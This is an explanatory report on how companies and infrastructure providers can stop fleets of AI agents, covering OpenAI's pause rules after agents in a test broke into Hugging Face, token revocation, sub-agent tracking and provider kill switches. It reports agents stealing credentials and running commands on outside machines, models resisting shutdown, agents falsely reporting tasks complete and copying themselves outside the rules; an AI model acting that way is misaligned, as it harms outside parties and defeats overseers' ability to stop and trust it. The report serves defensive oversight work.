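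If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, is trained or tested with tools. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI was then preparing for release, the requirement covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used for the inference it covers.

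On 27 June the run continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run continues only if someone can show that the alarm is false. When misbehaviour is rare, most alarms probably are false, but proving that within half an hour will often be hard. The rule will therefore probably cause many unnecessary pauses, unless staff routinely clear alarms on weak evidence. OpenAI leaves them some latitude, since it "expects" a pause and states no consequence for a responder who lets the agents run.

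The rule might have helped on 19 July. At 12:33, thirty minutes after the alarm, the agents were about two hours from reading the secrets, and the first stop was about five hours away. But the alarm concerned unusual activity by accounts on the package server, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later, so at 12:33 they may not have known which of the company's many runs to pause. OpenAI is building a tool to halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or test, which would let responders stop a whole category while they look for the source.

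OpenAI's two limits together allow up to 60 minutes between the first suspicion and the pause, which can be too long. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face server disclosed secrets to the agents for the first time, and by 05:04 working credentials were on the message board. A pause at 05:38, an hour after the disclosure, would have been too late to keep the credentials secret, though Hugging Face could have cancelled them if OpenAI had warned it. The pause would still have come more than ten hours before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines.

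### When nobody answers

The 30-minute rule applies when staff answer the page but remain in doubt. In late August, OpenAI was still working on software to end a test when nobody responds. Until such software is running, agents keep going after an unanswered page until someone orders a stop, an arrangement called default-continue. Under a default-stop rule, a program pauses them after a set time unless someone clears the alarm. OpenAI says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues.

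The choice of default follows the same rule as any other stop, with hourly rates in place of totals. If a pause costs c an hour, the agents cause damage of r an hour when the alarm is real, and p is the probability that it is, default-stop is cheaper when

p > c ÷ r.

Suppose an alarm sounds at 2 am, the deadline for a response is 2.30 and the first responder sees the page at 8. A pause costs 20,000 dollars an hour, real misbehaviour would cost 2 million an hour, and a quarter of such alarms are real. Letting the agents run for those five and a half hours after the deadline costs an average of 2.75 million dollars, while pausing them costs 110,000. At these rates, stopping by default would be better even if only one alarm in fifty were real. A longer delay makes the wrong default more expensive but doesn't change which default is better.

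The calculation assumes that damage builds up steadily and that a pause does no harm beyond its hourly cost. The second assumption is reasonable for a test like ExploitGym, because no customer depends on the agents finishing overnight, but it would be a poor one for agents that relay a hospital's orders. Automatic stops also let outsiders halt the agents deliberately if they can set off the alarm. These are good reasons to limit what a default-stop rule covers, but they hardly apply to agents in a closed test, where OpenAI plans to use the rule first.

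OpenAI already has monitors that automatically halt an individual task when its model Astra does something that may be unauthorised, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). People using the model in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may get a chance to review the action and continue. A task sent through OpenAI's API, its interface for other companies' software, stops without that option. OpenAI warns that the monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly when an agent has been running for a long time.

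Axios reports that Anthropic's procedure can flag suspicious behaviour, stall a risky action and alert a person. Stalling stops a single step by default, which gives people time to respond without having to halt the agent. It works only on behaviour that the monitors recognise, and they missed half of Anthropic's simulated attacks in every trial. METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which were still unpatched when Axios reported on them. Axios adds that Anthropic has focused more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown.

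### What the companies paused

OpenAI ordered its broadest stop immediately after it discovered its part in the attack. It suspended inference with its most advanced models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The stop did not apply to customers' agents, and OpenAI reports no effect on its products. It restored a limited and more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each workload separately before letting it resume, giving priority to work on safety and alignment.

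OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, often as an agent with real tools, so pausing it halts agents as well as training. OpenAI continued with smaller-scale training but kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Some smaller experiments stayed on hold longer.

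The attack was only one of the reasons for these pauses. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused development work on Astra, which was not involved in the attack, and voluntarily told the US government about the delay. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But two weeks later, *Path to Astra* described the pause as a step taken after the attack to harden the training systems.

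In its posts, OpenAI does not name the person or committee that ordered the pauses or approved the restarts. OpenAI says the large run resumed once new safety and security requirements were in place. It wrote those requirements and judged that it had met them. The pauses were expensive by the company's account, which is some evidence that it took them seriously, but an outsider cannot tell whether the work resumed because the risk had fallen or because the delay had become too costly.

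In August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a similar pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own, and in September OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use. Axios notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a long pause could have left either one behind its competitors at an awkward time.

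### What the written frameworks provide

A company that pauses voluntarily can decide not to next time, and it can also withdraw a promise to pause. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules.

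OpenAI's counterpart, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models by what they can do. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then have stronger safeguards in place during development and before release. This rule would not have triggered a stop in July, because Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were therefore below it in the company's own assessment. Those models became dangerous through what they did in a particular test, which a capability threshold does not measure.

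OpenAI has responded by adding an evaluation of Astra's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) that can block even internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. It is also extending its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which is separate from the framework. Besides the list of behaviours that staff must escalate, the plan is meant to name the teams that must respond and specify who may pause or end activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. In August, OpenAI was still mostly describing what the plan would contain.

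Only seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey contain binding requirements to stop. None sets the terms of a restart or fully covers how to coordinate an interruption or what to preserve. OpenAI's planned additions address coordination and assign the decision to resume, but the company has not published the conditions for resuming. Its staff went beyond its written rules on preservation when they kept the server's storage on 5 July before rebuilding the server. However, nobody outside OpenAI could enforce any of these measures.

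Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm. By their classification, nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent of the incidents. Where a stop had been possible, cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical capacity to carry it out. The attack on Hugging Face does not fit that pattern. The staff on call could apparently have ended the ExploitGym run on 27 June, but they had no rule that made stopping the normal response to such a finding.

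### Duty staff, executives or the board

Within a 30-minute limit, only the staff on duty can decide. They see the alarm first and can often halt a run themselves. But they have only part of the information, and a junior engineer who halts an expensive run at night may fear being blamed if nothing turns out to be wrong. On 27 June, the staff on duty decided to continue.

Executives can call in every team and weigh the effects on the whole company, as OpenAI's did once the scale of the attack was clear. But they are slower to reach, and they are also responsible for launch dates and revenue. A board takes even longer to reach. At OpenAI, oversight belongs to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Such a committee cannot judge an alarm at 2 am, but it can approve the rule in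 advance and later review alarms that did not lead to a shutdown.

Stopping a run need not require the same rank as continuing one. Stopping one test by mistake usually wastes some computing time, whereas continuing by mistake can harm people outside the company. It would therefore make sense to let anyone on duty pause a single run, with no penalty for a false alarm, and to require a second signature from outside the team to continue after an unexplained alarm. Restarting after a confirmed break-in would need approval from an executive and someone responsible for safety. Under these rules, OpenAI's staff would have needed further approval on both 27 June and 7 July.

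The extra signature would have helped only if the person signing had known the relevant facts. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and responders had seen it again on 27 June, but the leaders of the July response did not realize it was important. Whoever approves a restart would have to ask the teams that have worked with the model what they saw, which takes longer than reading a report on the repaired server.

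Deciding to halt a whole fleet that serves customers is harder, because a false alarm would interrupt everyone's work. A company can reasonably reserve that decision for an executive, as long as the authority passes to the duty officer if no executive answers within a fixed time. Without that fallback, the agents would keep running whenever no executive could be reached.

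## Stopping the agents: sessions, sub-agents and credentials

After someone decides to stop a fleet, the staff who run the agent software have to turn the decision into commands. Suppose the clerk wakes the wholesaler's head of IT, who decides to stop the agents that edit suppliers' records. That job began with one orchestrator, which started five agents. Each of those started five more, and each of those another five, so 156 agents are now running (1 + 5 + 25 + 125). If the IT staff close only the orchestrator, the other 155 keep running.

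Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so stopping an agent must not depend on its cooperation. Staff instead act on the programs, accounts and queues around the model, but no single step stops everything.

| Step | What it ends | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Block new runs | Launches and automatic restarts | Every agent already running |
| End sessions | Exchanges between the known agents and the model | Scripts the agents have started, and sessions nobody has listed |
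| Halt the orchestrator | New instructions to sub-agents | Sub-agents with work in hand |
| Find and halt the sub-agents | Every agent on the list | Agents missing from the list |
| Revoke credentials | Access to services that check for revocation | Access to other services until the credentials expire |
| Cancel queued jobs | Work waiting in the company's own systems | Jobs waiting in other companies' systems |
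| Deal with actions already sent | Whatever the recipients can reverse | Everything else |

Blocking new runs comes first because many agent programs replace whatever fails. If the orchestrator's program treats a halted sub-agent as a crash, it may start a replacement. If each of the newest sub-agents then started five more, that would add 625 agents, four times as many as the staff set out to stop.

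A session is one continuous run of an agent, with its instructions and history. Ending it cuts the agent off from the model, but the agent may already have started a script it wrote to change each record in a list of suppliers. The script doesn't need the model, so it can keep running for as long as its password works. Jobs scheduled for later, such as six in the morning, will still run too, because their sessions haven't started yet. Some business platforms also store an agent's plan separately from the job carrying it out, so an administrator has to cancel both.

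NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the accounts that software uses, advises companies to end the live session, or the orchestrator's control of it, before revoking credentials. An agent that is still running may be able to fetch new ones. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, describes how an agent can hold a signed document that identifies it and exchange that document for a token that opens a store of passwords. If staff cancel the token but leave the document valid, the agent can request another token.

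### What 155 agents can do with an hour

A token is a temporary credential that an agent sends with each request. Many services check only its signature and expiry time, which they can do without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but these services will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

Okta, which sells identity software, describes a kill switch with three manual steps. An administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises the agent. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the manual for another product, describes the same behaviour for suspended agents and those that an administrator has permanently revoked. An agent can therefore still be changing records while the administrator's screen shows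 it as "revoked".

Suppose the 155 agents hold tokens that last an hour, and the services they use do not check for revocation. At two actions a minute each, the agents can take 155 × 2 × 60 = 18,600 further actions in the worst case, where every token is new. If the expiry times are evenly spread, the average token has half an hour left and the total is about 9,300. Both figures assume that the agents can still reach a model and that staff have blocked renewals. If the tokens keep renewing, there is no upper limit.

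The simplest improvement is to shorten token lifetimes. With five-minute tokens, the worst case falls to 1,550 actions, although the agents need twelve times as many renewals. In IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends time-bound credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". But renewal is usually automatic, so somebody still has to block it to stop the agents. Short-lived tokens act as a default-stop rule only if renewal also ends when nobody answers an alarm.

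Alternatively, a service can check with the issuer whether a token is still valid. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, a manual page from a search software company, says that after a revocation, existing tokens stop working "at the next validation". The delay depends on how often the service validates tokens. If it reuses each answer for a minute to save time, the 155 agents can take up to 310 more actions.

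Online checks put a heavy load on the token issuer when the fleet is large. If 30,000 agents each cause a check every 30 seconds, the issuer has to answer 1,000 checks a second. The company must also decide what a service should do when it cannot reach the issuer. If the service accepts tokens anyway, revocation fails during an outage, and if it refuses them, the outage shuts down the fleet. Refusing seems the better choice for bank transfers, while accepting may be tolerable for agents that only read a product catalogue.

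Checking does not help with tokens that nobody has cancelled. If an administrator cancels 155 tokens by hand at ten seconds each, the job takes 26 minutes, and the agents perform about 4,000 actions in that time. The administrator can avoid this delay if the orchestrator holds the top credential and every other agent's credential depends on the one above it, because cancelling the orchestrator's credential then invalidates all the others.

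| Arrangement | Cancellations needed | Further actions by the 155 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens, no checks | None has any effect | Up to 18,600 |
| Five-minute tokens, no checks | None has any effect | Up to 1,550 |
| Separate tokens, checks at every action | 155 | About 4,000 if cancelled by hand |
| Tokens from one parent, checks once a minute | 1 | Up to 310 |
| Tokens from one parent, checks at every action | 1 | Almost none |

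ATXP, which sells separate accounts for agents, warns in *How to Revoke Agent Access Without Breaking Your Pipeline* that most teams give all their agents the same key, so revoking it for one agent revokes it for all. In a mass shutdown, revoking a shared key is fast and requires no list. But it would also stop the wholesaler's other 144 agents, including those preparing Monday's legitimate payments.

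### Revocation along a chain of delegation

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal framework that uses derived credentials, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A registry would link each agent to a legally responsible person. When an agent delegates work, the sub-agent's credential could not permit more than the credential it derives from. Revoking the orchestrator's authority would invalidate every credential below it, without a separate instruction for each sub-agent.

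The framework relies on checkpoints that examine an agent's actions before they take effect. The company's control system would send the revocation to its own checkpoints and to those of the businesses the agent deals with, and the checkpoints would then refuse the agent's requests. A business that had not received the message would keep accepting the credential until it expired, so even this scheme needs short-lived credentials.

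Copies are harder to stop. If an agent copies itself outside the rules, the copy has no derived credential, so the revocation does not reach it. Blycha and colleagues answer that participating businesses would turn the copy away because it has no valid authority. Once the revocation arrived, they would also refuse a copy that presented the old credential. This should work for a bank that belongs to the scheme, but the copy could still use a website that accepts any visitor.

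The proposal also lets the parties agree on notice periods, and on time to fix a breach, before a revocation takes effect. Such delays are sensible in a commercial dispute but dangerous when an agent is corrupting records, so contracts would need an exception for emergencies. Where stopping an agent completely would cause large losses, the framework can narrow its permissions instead. For example, the wholesaler could let its agents read suppliers' records but not change them. No deployment has yet shown how well any of this works, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation and a formal threat model among the open questions.

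### Finding the sub-agents

Without derived credentials, the staff need a list of the agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every agent instance its own identifier, much as an operating system numbers each running program. An instance is a model working for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools, so two agents on the same model would have different identifiers. A cryptographic scheme would have to protect the identifiers against forgery.

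Such an identifier could link sub-agents to the agent that created them. Existing tools do this poorly. OAuth tokens, the usual way to give software limited access to an account, apply to one service at a time. Chan and colleagues point out that these tokens can't link an agent's activity across services or link a sub-agent to its creator. IP addresses can change, and several users may share one.

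The wholesaler needs a log with an entry for every launch: the new agent's identifier, its parent's identifier, the machine it runs on and the credentials it received. A program can start from the orchestrator, follow the entries down through three generations and find all 155. The program that launches the agents should write this log, because the agents' reports are unreliable. *Agents of Chaos* (Natalie Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases in which agents reported that a task was complete when the system's state contradicted the report. If the orchestrator reports that its sub-agents have stopped, the staff still have to check the servers and the suppliers' database.

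A registry would collect such identifiers in one place. Chan and colleagues leave open whether one should exist, but companies already sell catalogues of agents. Salesforce describes its MuleSoft Agent Registry as a central catalogue where developers and other agents can find agents and tools. A catalogue meant for reuse, unlike a shutdown list, might contain one entry for "supplier records agent" while 156 copies are running. MuleSoft does claim that its gateway carries an agent's identity through every hand-off to another agent, and a shutdown list would need that information.

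Identifiers help only where other parties recognise them. Attackers can steal them, and could use leaked logs to find agents worth attacking. For services that cannot tell one agent from another, Chan and colleagues suggest a separate entrance for agents, which a service could close during an incident while keeping the ordinary one open for people. Closing it requires no list of agent identifiers, but it shuts out every harmless agent and misses any agent that uses the ordinary entrance.

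### MuleSoft's four sizes of stop

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch works at four levels, and none quite suits the wholesaler. Stopping a request or a session blocks too little, stopping the orchestrator leaves 155 agents running, and stopping the account halts all 300. The head of IT wants to stop an agent together with everything it has started. To do that for the orchestrator, the staff would have to block 156 identities, or one if all the agents share it.

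MuleSoft's announcement makes strong claims for the product. MuleSoft promises to revoke a stopped agent's tokens "instantly", and adds that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The company also says that a stop blocks the agent at every model proxy at once. (A model proxy is a server that passes an agent's requests on to the model.)

The setup instructions describe something more limited. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the switch blocks an agent's identity only at proxies where an administrator has applied the policy, so any proxy the administrator forgot stays open. The feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves, and they must register each agent beforehand. Blocking the proxy also does not affect a script already running with a valid password for the suppliers' database. The promised token revocation would cut off the script's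 access if it works and the database checks for revocation.

A person has to review each flagged agent before the product quarantines it. This protects against false alarms, but the "instant" stop happens only after the reviewer clicks. By default, the monitor waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and kind of anomaly. If the reviewer misses the first alert, an agent taking two actions a minute could take 120 more before the alert repeats.

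MuleSoft argues that operators will stop an agent sooner if a mistaken stop is easy to undo. Its Restore command returns an agent to the state it was in before the stop, and the company says a false alarm interrupts work for only a few seconds. The argument about incentives is good, since a night-shift engineer who can undo a mistake has less reason to hesitate. But the pause lasts until somebody recognises the mistake, which may take hours. Restore also resets only the agent, and a colleague may have corrected the same record by hand in the meantime.

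The product also offers a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop, which cuts the agent's traffic immediately. A soft stop suits an agent halfway through a correct update of two linked databases, but not one halfway through replacing suppliers' bank details with wrong ones.

### NVIDIA Sentry and separate hardware

A control program on the same machine as the agent is vulnerable if the agent gains control of that machine. NVIDIA's Sentry system runs on a data processing unit, a chip that handles network traffic and security separately from the processor on which the agent runs. NVIDIA (2026) claims that Sentry contains threats in milliseconds. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), in one of NVIDIA's server designs the unit sits between the agent and its model, so it can monitor the agent independently and quarantine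 it if the agent tries to cross its software boundary.

NVIDIA's OpenShell software sets that boundary. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes how it runs each agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) while a supervisor program checks the agent's outgoing requests. NVIDIA says the model's output cannot influence this enforcement because it happens outside the agent's process. Blycha and colleagues note that restarting an OpenShell sandbox gives the agent fresh credentials and invalidates the old ones.

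The milliseconds figure comes from NVIDIA itself and covers only the last part of a stop. An agent that acts every thirty seconds would do no more damage if the quarantine took a whole second. Sentry's ability to act without waiting for a person matters more, but it can act only when an agent violates a boundary. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* calls it a safety net rather than a universal off switch, because it enforces limits set in advance. The wholesaler's agents have permission to edit bank details, so entering a wrong account number would not violate a boundary.

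Sentry is optional and requires supported hardware. It could not reach an agent on an ordinary rented server, so the wholesaler would depend on the cloud company or a network operator to stop that agent from outside the machine.

### Proving that a stop order is genuine

Anyone who can forge a stop order can shut down a company's agents. MuleSoft says staff can trigger its switch from the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams, as well as from its own console or through a direct software connection. Using chat saves time outside working hours. But if the chat account were the only check, someone who stole one employee's password could stop all the company's agents.

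Forging a shutdown order may require very little. In a case that Perez takes from *Agents of Chaos*, an agent shut itself down for a stranger using its owner's display name. The agent both judged whether the order was genuine and carried it out, and it based its judgment on a name that anyone can edit. In the study, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, files and the ability to run commands. Some of the researchers' requests were ordinary, and others were attempts to make the agents misbehave. The study presents eleven selected cases, so it doesn't show how often agents would fall for a false name.

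A safer design sends the order to the control program instead of the agent. The program checks a digital signature, which only someone with the right secret key can produce, and looks up whether that person may stop these agents. It also checks the order's timestamp and serial number, so that nobody can record a genuine order and resend it later. A company might accept one signature for a single agent and require two for the whole account, as long as a second person is always on call.

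An order to resume needs at least as much protection as an order to stop. Someone misusing the wholesaler's agents would want to keep them running, and would have reason to forge a Restore command soon after the head of IT had stopped them.

Authentication can also lock out the people authorized to stop the agents. If the head of IT signs in through the same server that the stop disables, she may lose her access halfway through. The accounts and keys for stopping agents should therefore be separate from those that a stop revokes. MuleSoft advises customers to rehearse both a stop and a restore on an agent that does no real work. Such a rehearsal would reveal this mistake before an emergency.

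### Actions already sent

By the time the last agent halts, some of what it did is already under other people's control. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, standard ways to void or undo what an agent has done. Banks can already void fraudulent transactions, and the operator of a messaging system could withdraw messages that spread malicious instructions from agent to agent. To roll back, the wholesaler would ask the bank to hold every payment to an account number that changed on Saturday night, and would restore the suppliers' records from a copy made before then.

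A rollback depends on the recipient, who may refuse, for example because they have already shipped the goods. Easy rollbacks could also make companies careless about monitoring, because someone else would bear part of the cost of a mistake. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with the user paying a premium and a share of each loss. Some actions cannot be rolled back at all, such as revealing a confidential price list to a stranger.

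Revocation does not always cancel the company's legal obligations either. Blycha and colleagues point out that under common law, a business that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith without knowing of the revocation. If one of the wholesaler's agents orders goods at 00:10, ten minutes after the head of IT withdrew its authority, the wholesaler may still have to pay for them. The staff therefore have to notify suppliers and the bank as well as stop the software. On a Saturday night, an automatic notice will reach most of the hundreds of suppliers sooner than telephone calls would.

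## Stops held by model providers, cloud companies and networks

When the company that runs a fleet of agents cannot or will not stop it, the firms it rents from may be able to. Suppose a freight broker has 400 agents that book truck unloading slots on a port's website. The agents use a rented model, and 240 of them run on one cloud company's servers and 160 on another's. After a faulty update, they repeatedly book and cancel slots. Each agent sends six requests a minute, so the website receives 2,400 a minute, and drivers cannot get a slot.

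The table shows who could interrupt AI agents and the drawbacks of doing so. An API account is a customer's account for sending requests to a provider's model, and an endpoint is the internet address where the provider's servers answer those requests. A region is a group of data centres that a cloud company runs in one area.

| Level | Owner | Who may instruct the owner today | What stops | What survives | Who else is hit |
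|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API account | Model provider | The customer, a court, or the provider's own judgement under its contract | The customer's inference | Running scripts, and agents with a second model | The customer's other products on that account |
| Model endpoint | Model provider, or a cloud company that resells the model | The provider itself, a court, or a government with the legal power | Inference for everyone who uses the endpoint | Other endpoints and downloaded copies | Every other customer |
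| Cloud account | Cloud company | The customer, a court, a government, or the company's own judgement under its contract | The customer's servers at that company | Servers at other companies | The customer's website and records, if they share the account |
| Cloud region | Cloud company | The company itself, or a court or government with the legal power | All servers in the region | Work that moves elsewhere | Everyone in the region, and often its neighbours |
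| Internet address or domain | Network operator for an address, registrar for a domain | The owner's own judgement under its contract, or a court | Traffic to an address, or lookups of a name | The programs themselves | Anyone who shares the address or name |

### API accounts and model endpoints

Cancelling the broker's API key has a wider effect than any other single measure against the broker alone, because all 400 agents need inference for their next action, whichever cloud they run on. If the broker's customer-service chatbot uses the same account, it stops working too.

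Closing the endpoint would stop the same 400 agents, along with every other customer's agents. Google came close to doing this by accident on 27 February 2026, when a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that all its Gemini models share and customers received errors for almost two hours (Google Cloud, 2026). The fault also affected Google Cloud's customer support, so some customers may have had trouble reporting it.

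A stop by a model provider hits many firms at once. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to be at greater risk, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, advises firms to find alternative models in advance. That is sensible preparation for an outage, but it weakens the provider's stop, because the backup also takes over when someone has ordered the shutdown.

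### Cloud accounts and regions

A cloud company can suspend the broker's account without knowing anything about AI, since the agents are ordinary programs on its servers. But each company can stop only the agents on its own servers. If the first company suspends the account, requests to the port fall from 2,400 a minute to 960. If the broker's launch program then replaces the 240 missing agents on the second cloud, requests return to 2,400 a minute a few minutes later, perhaps after the port's staff have told the drivers that the problem is over. The suspension may also lock the broker out of the logs it needs to find the remaining agents.

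Shutting down a region is much blunter. A power failure at one of Google's three London zones (the separate parts of a region) gives some idea of the effects. Servers there went down at 7 am on 20 October 2026, and nine minutes later Google's systems and customers' programs began moving work to the other two zones. This used up the spare capacity, so customers whose servers had never lost power also got errors. The disruption lasted just over six hours.

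Customers want their work to move automatically during an outage, but in a deliberate shutdown the harmful agents would move too. When one zone went offline, Google's data-processing service, Dataflow, sent new batch jobs elsewhere within about a minute. Customers could not cancel jobs already in that zone until it came back, and those jobs then recovered without losing data. Anyone who shuts down a zone to stop agents should therefore cancel the agents' jobs first, or the agents may resume when the zone comes back.

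### Internet addresses and domains

The port can block the agents' internet addresses itself or ask its network operator to do so. Replacement agents arrive from new addresses, however. Cloud companies also reassign addresses, so a block may later shut out a harmless customer. Large networks also reroute traffic around a break. After a fire at a Delhi data centre in June 2026 forced an emergency shutdown of networking equipment, Google rerouted its traffic, and customers around Delhi, Mumbai and Chennai had intermittent delays.

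A domain is the readable name that computers look up to find a numerical address. The registrar that manages a domain can suspend it, but this would hardly help the port, because the agents only send requests out and would keep booking after the broker's website and email went down. Suspending a domain is more useful when the agents need to find something by its name, such as a shared message board.

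Network stops also leave the machines running. When Facebook disappeared from the internet on 4 October 2021, it looked from outside as if someone had "pulled the cables" from its data centres, according to Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*. Facebook (2021) explains that its name servers, which translate domains into addresses, were still working but unreachable. Agents cut off this way would halt if they reach their model over the internet, because they would lose inference, but those with a model on their own machine could keep working with the files they already had.

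### What two suspension clauses allow

A provider or cloud company does not need a court's permission to cut off its own customer if the contract allows it. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company may suspend access if it reasonably believes any of the following:

- There is a risk to its services or an attack on them.
- The customer or its users are breaking the law, Anthropic's policies or its restrictions on use.
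- The law forbids Anthropic to serve the customer, or doing so would become materially more expensive.

Anthropic may also suspend customers if one of its own suppliers cuts it off.

Harm to an outsider is not on the list. The broker's agents are flooding the port's website by mistake, so Anthropic would have to conclude that the flood breaks a law or a policy. It probably could, since a reasonable belief is enough. Otherwise it can end the contract without giving a reason, but only with 30 days' notice. OpenAI's general terms of use, which ConductAtlas (2026) quotes, are broader and allow a suspension if use of the service could harm "anyone else". (The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's clause comes from a contract for businesses.)

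Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has a clearer right to help the port. Its customer agreement of June 2026 lets it suspend an account immediately, on notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to "any third party". AWS may also end the agreement at once to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", so an official may not need a binding order. Customers must suspend any of their own users whom they find breaking the agreement. If the broker rented its agents from a software firm that ran them on AWS, the firm would have to suspend the broker on finding such a breach.

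In this case the cloud company has the stronger right to act, but the model provider has better evidence. AWS promises not to look at customers' content except to maintain or provide its services or to obey the law. Anthropic receives the agents' prompts but must treat them as the customer's confidential information, so it cannot show them to the port unless the law requires it. Anthropic could still suspend the broker based on what it sees.

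Both clauses permit a suspension but do not require one, and the port is not a party to either contract. A mistaken suspension costs the supplier little in damages, since Anthropic accepts no liability for a customer's losses. AWS may keep charging fees during a suspension. But neither contract penalises the supplier for letting the agents run.

If the suppliers refuse, the port can go to court. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on cutting the power to AI systems, concludes that US authorities would also realistically have to go to court if private firms did not act voluntarily. Even an urgent hearing is likely to take hours, and the port receives 144,000 requests an hour.

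### Finding the right firm to call

The port can use the questions that Feldgoise and colleagues wrote for officials: where the incident originates, which stop is least disruptive, who owns it and how to verify that it worked.

If the agents log in under the broker's name, the port can trace them in a minute. If they book as guests, the port sees only bookings from many IP addresses. Public registers show which cloud companies hold those addresses, and the cloud companies can work out which customer was using each one. But as with the wholesaler's agents, nothing looks wrong to the cloud companies or to the model provider, which sees only requests for a better slot. Only the broker knows that each agent should have booked once and stopped.

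The least disruptive stop may be one that the victim imposes. The port can lock the broker's booking accounts, much as Hugging Face shut out agents whose owner it did not know. This affects only the broker, but the agents can still flood another port's website. The broker can prevent that by halting the booking agents and leaving everything else running, if someone who knows how to do so can be reached. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, which found that 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time.

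If the broker does not respond, the best remaining choice is to cancel its API key, which requires one company's cooperation instead of two. But the port cannot tell from a booking which model produced it, so it does not know which provider to call. The cloud companies would have to pass on the port's complaint. They could give the provider the addresses and times of the servers' connections, which the provider could match against its own logs to find the account. These steps are not technically difficult, but each handover requires someone to trust a stranger at another firm.

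Several parties also have to help verify the stop. The provider can confirm that no inference is running on the cancelled key, but the agents may have switched to another model. The port can see its traffic fall, but traffic would also fall for a few minutes if only one cloud company acted. The broker's launch log and both clouds' server lists would together show whether the agents had stopped.

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends that organisations rehearse shutdowns with a "stand-down drill". They would check that agents have lost their access and stopped acting, and would include agents that work as a team. The broker's drill would need to cover both clouds, because a test on one would not show whether the launch program restarts the agents on the other.

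### Why downloadable models have no provider-level stop

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, for anyone to download. A user with suitable hardware can then run a private copy. Requests to that copy don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer has no key to cancel or endpoint to close. The developer can take the file off its website or withdraw the licence, but neither step switches off a copy that somebody already has.

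If a hosting company runs such a model for its customers, the host, rather than the developer, can stop them from using it by cancelling their accounts. If the broker had installed a copy on its rented servers, the port would have to rely on the broker, the two cloud companies and network blocks. If the servers were in the broker's own office, the port would have to rely on the broker and network blocks alone.

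Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point notes in ITPro that AI also runs on phones and laptops, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". She is right about a worldwide shutdown of a popular model. One company's fleet is easier to find, because 400 agents need a lot of hardware and somebody pays for it. Even so, Colgan and colleagues list the difficulty of physically locating an agent as one of five reasons an order to cut its power could fail.

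### Google's red button and Facebook's lost tools

A company normally sends a stop order through its own systems, which may be broken when it needs them. On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud had a worldwide outage. Ventrata, a customer, reprinted Google's full incident report on its status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within its limits. Google had added a new check in May and installed it one region at a time, but nothing during the installation triggered the faulty code. Then a policy record with blank fields entered the system and spread around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

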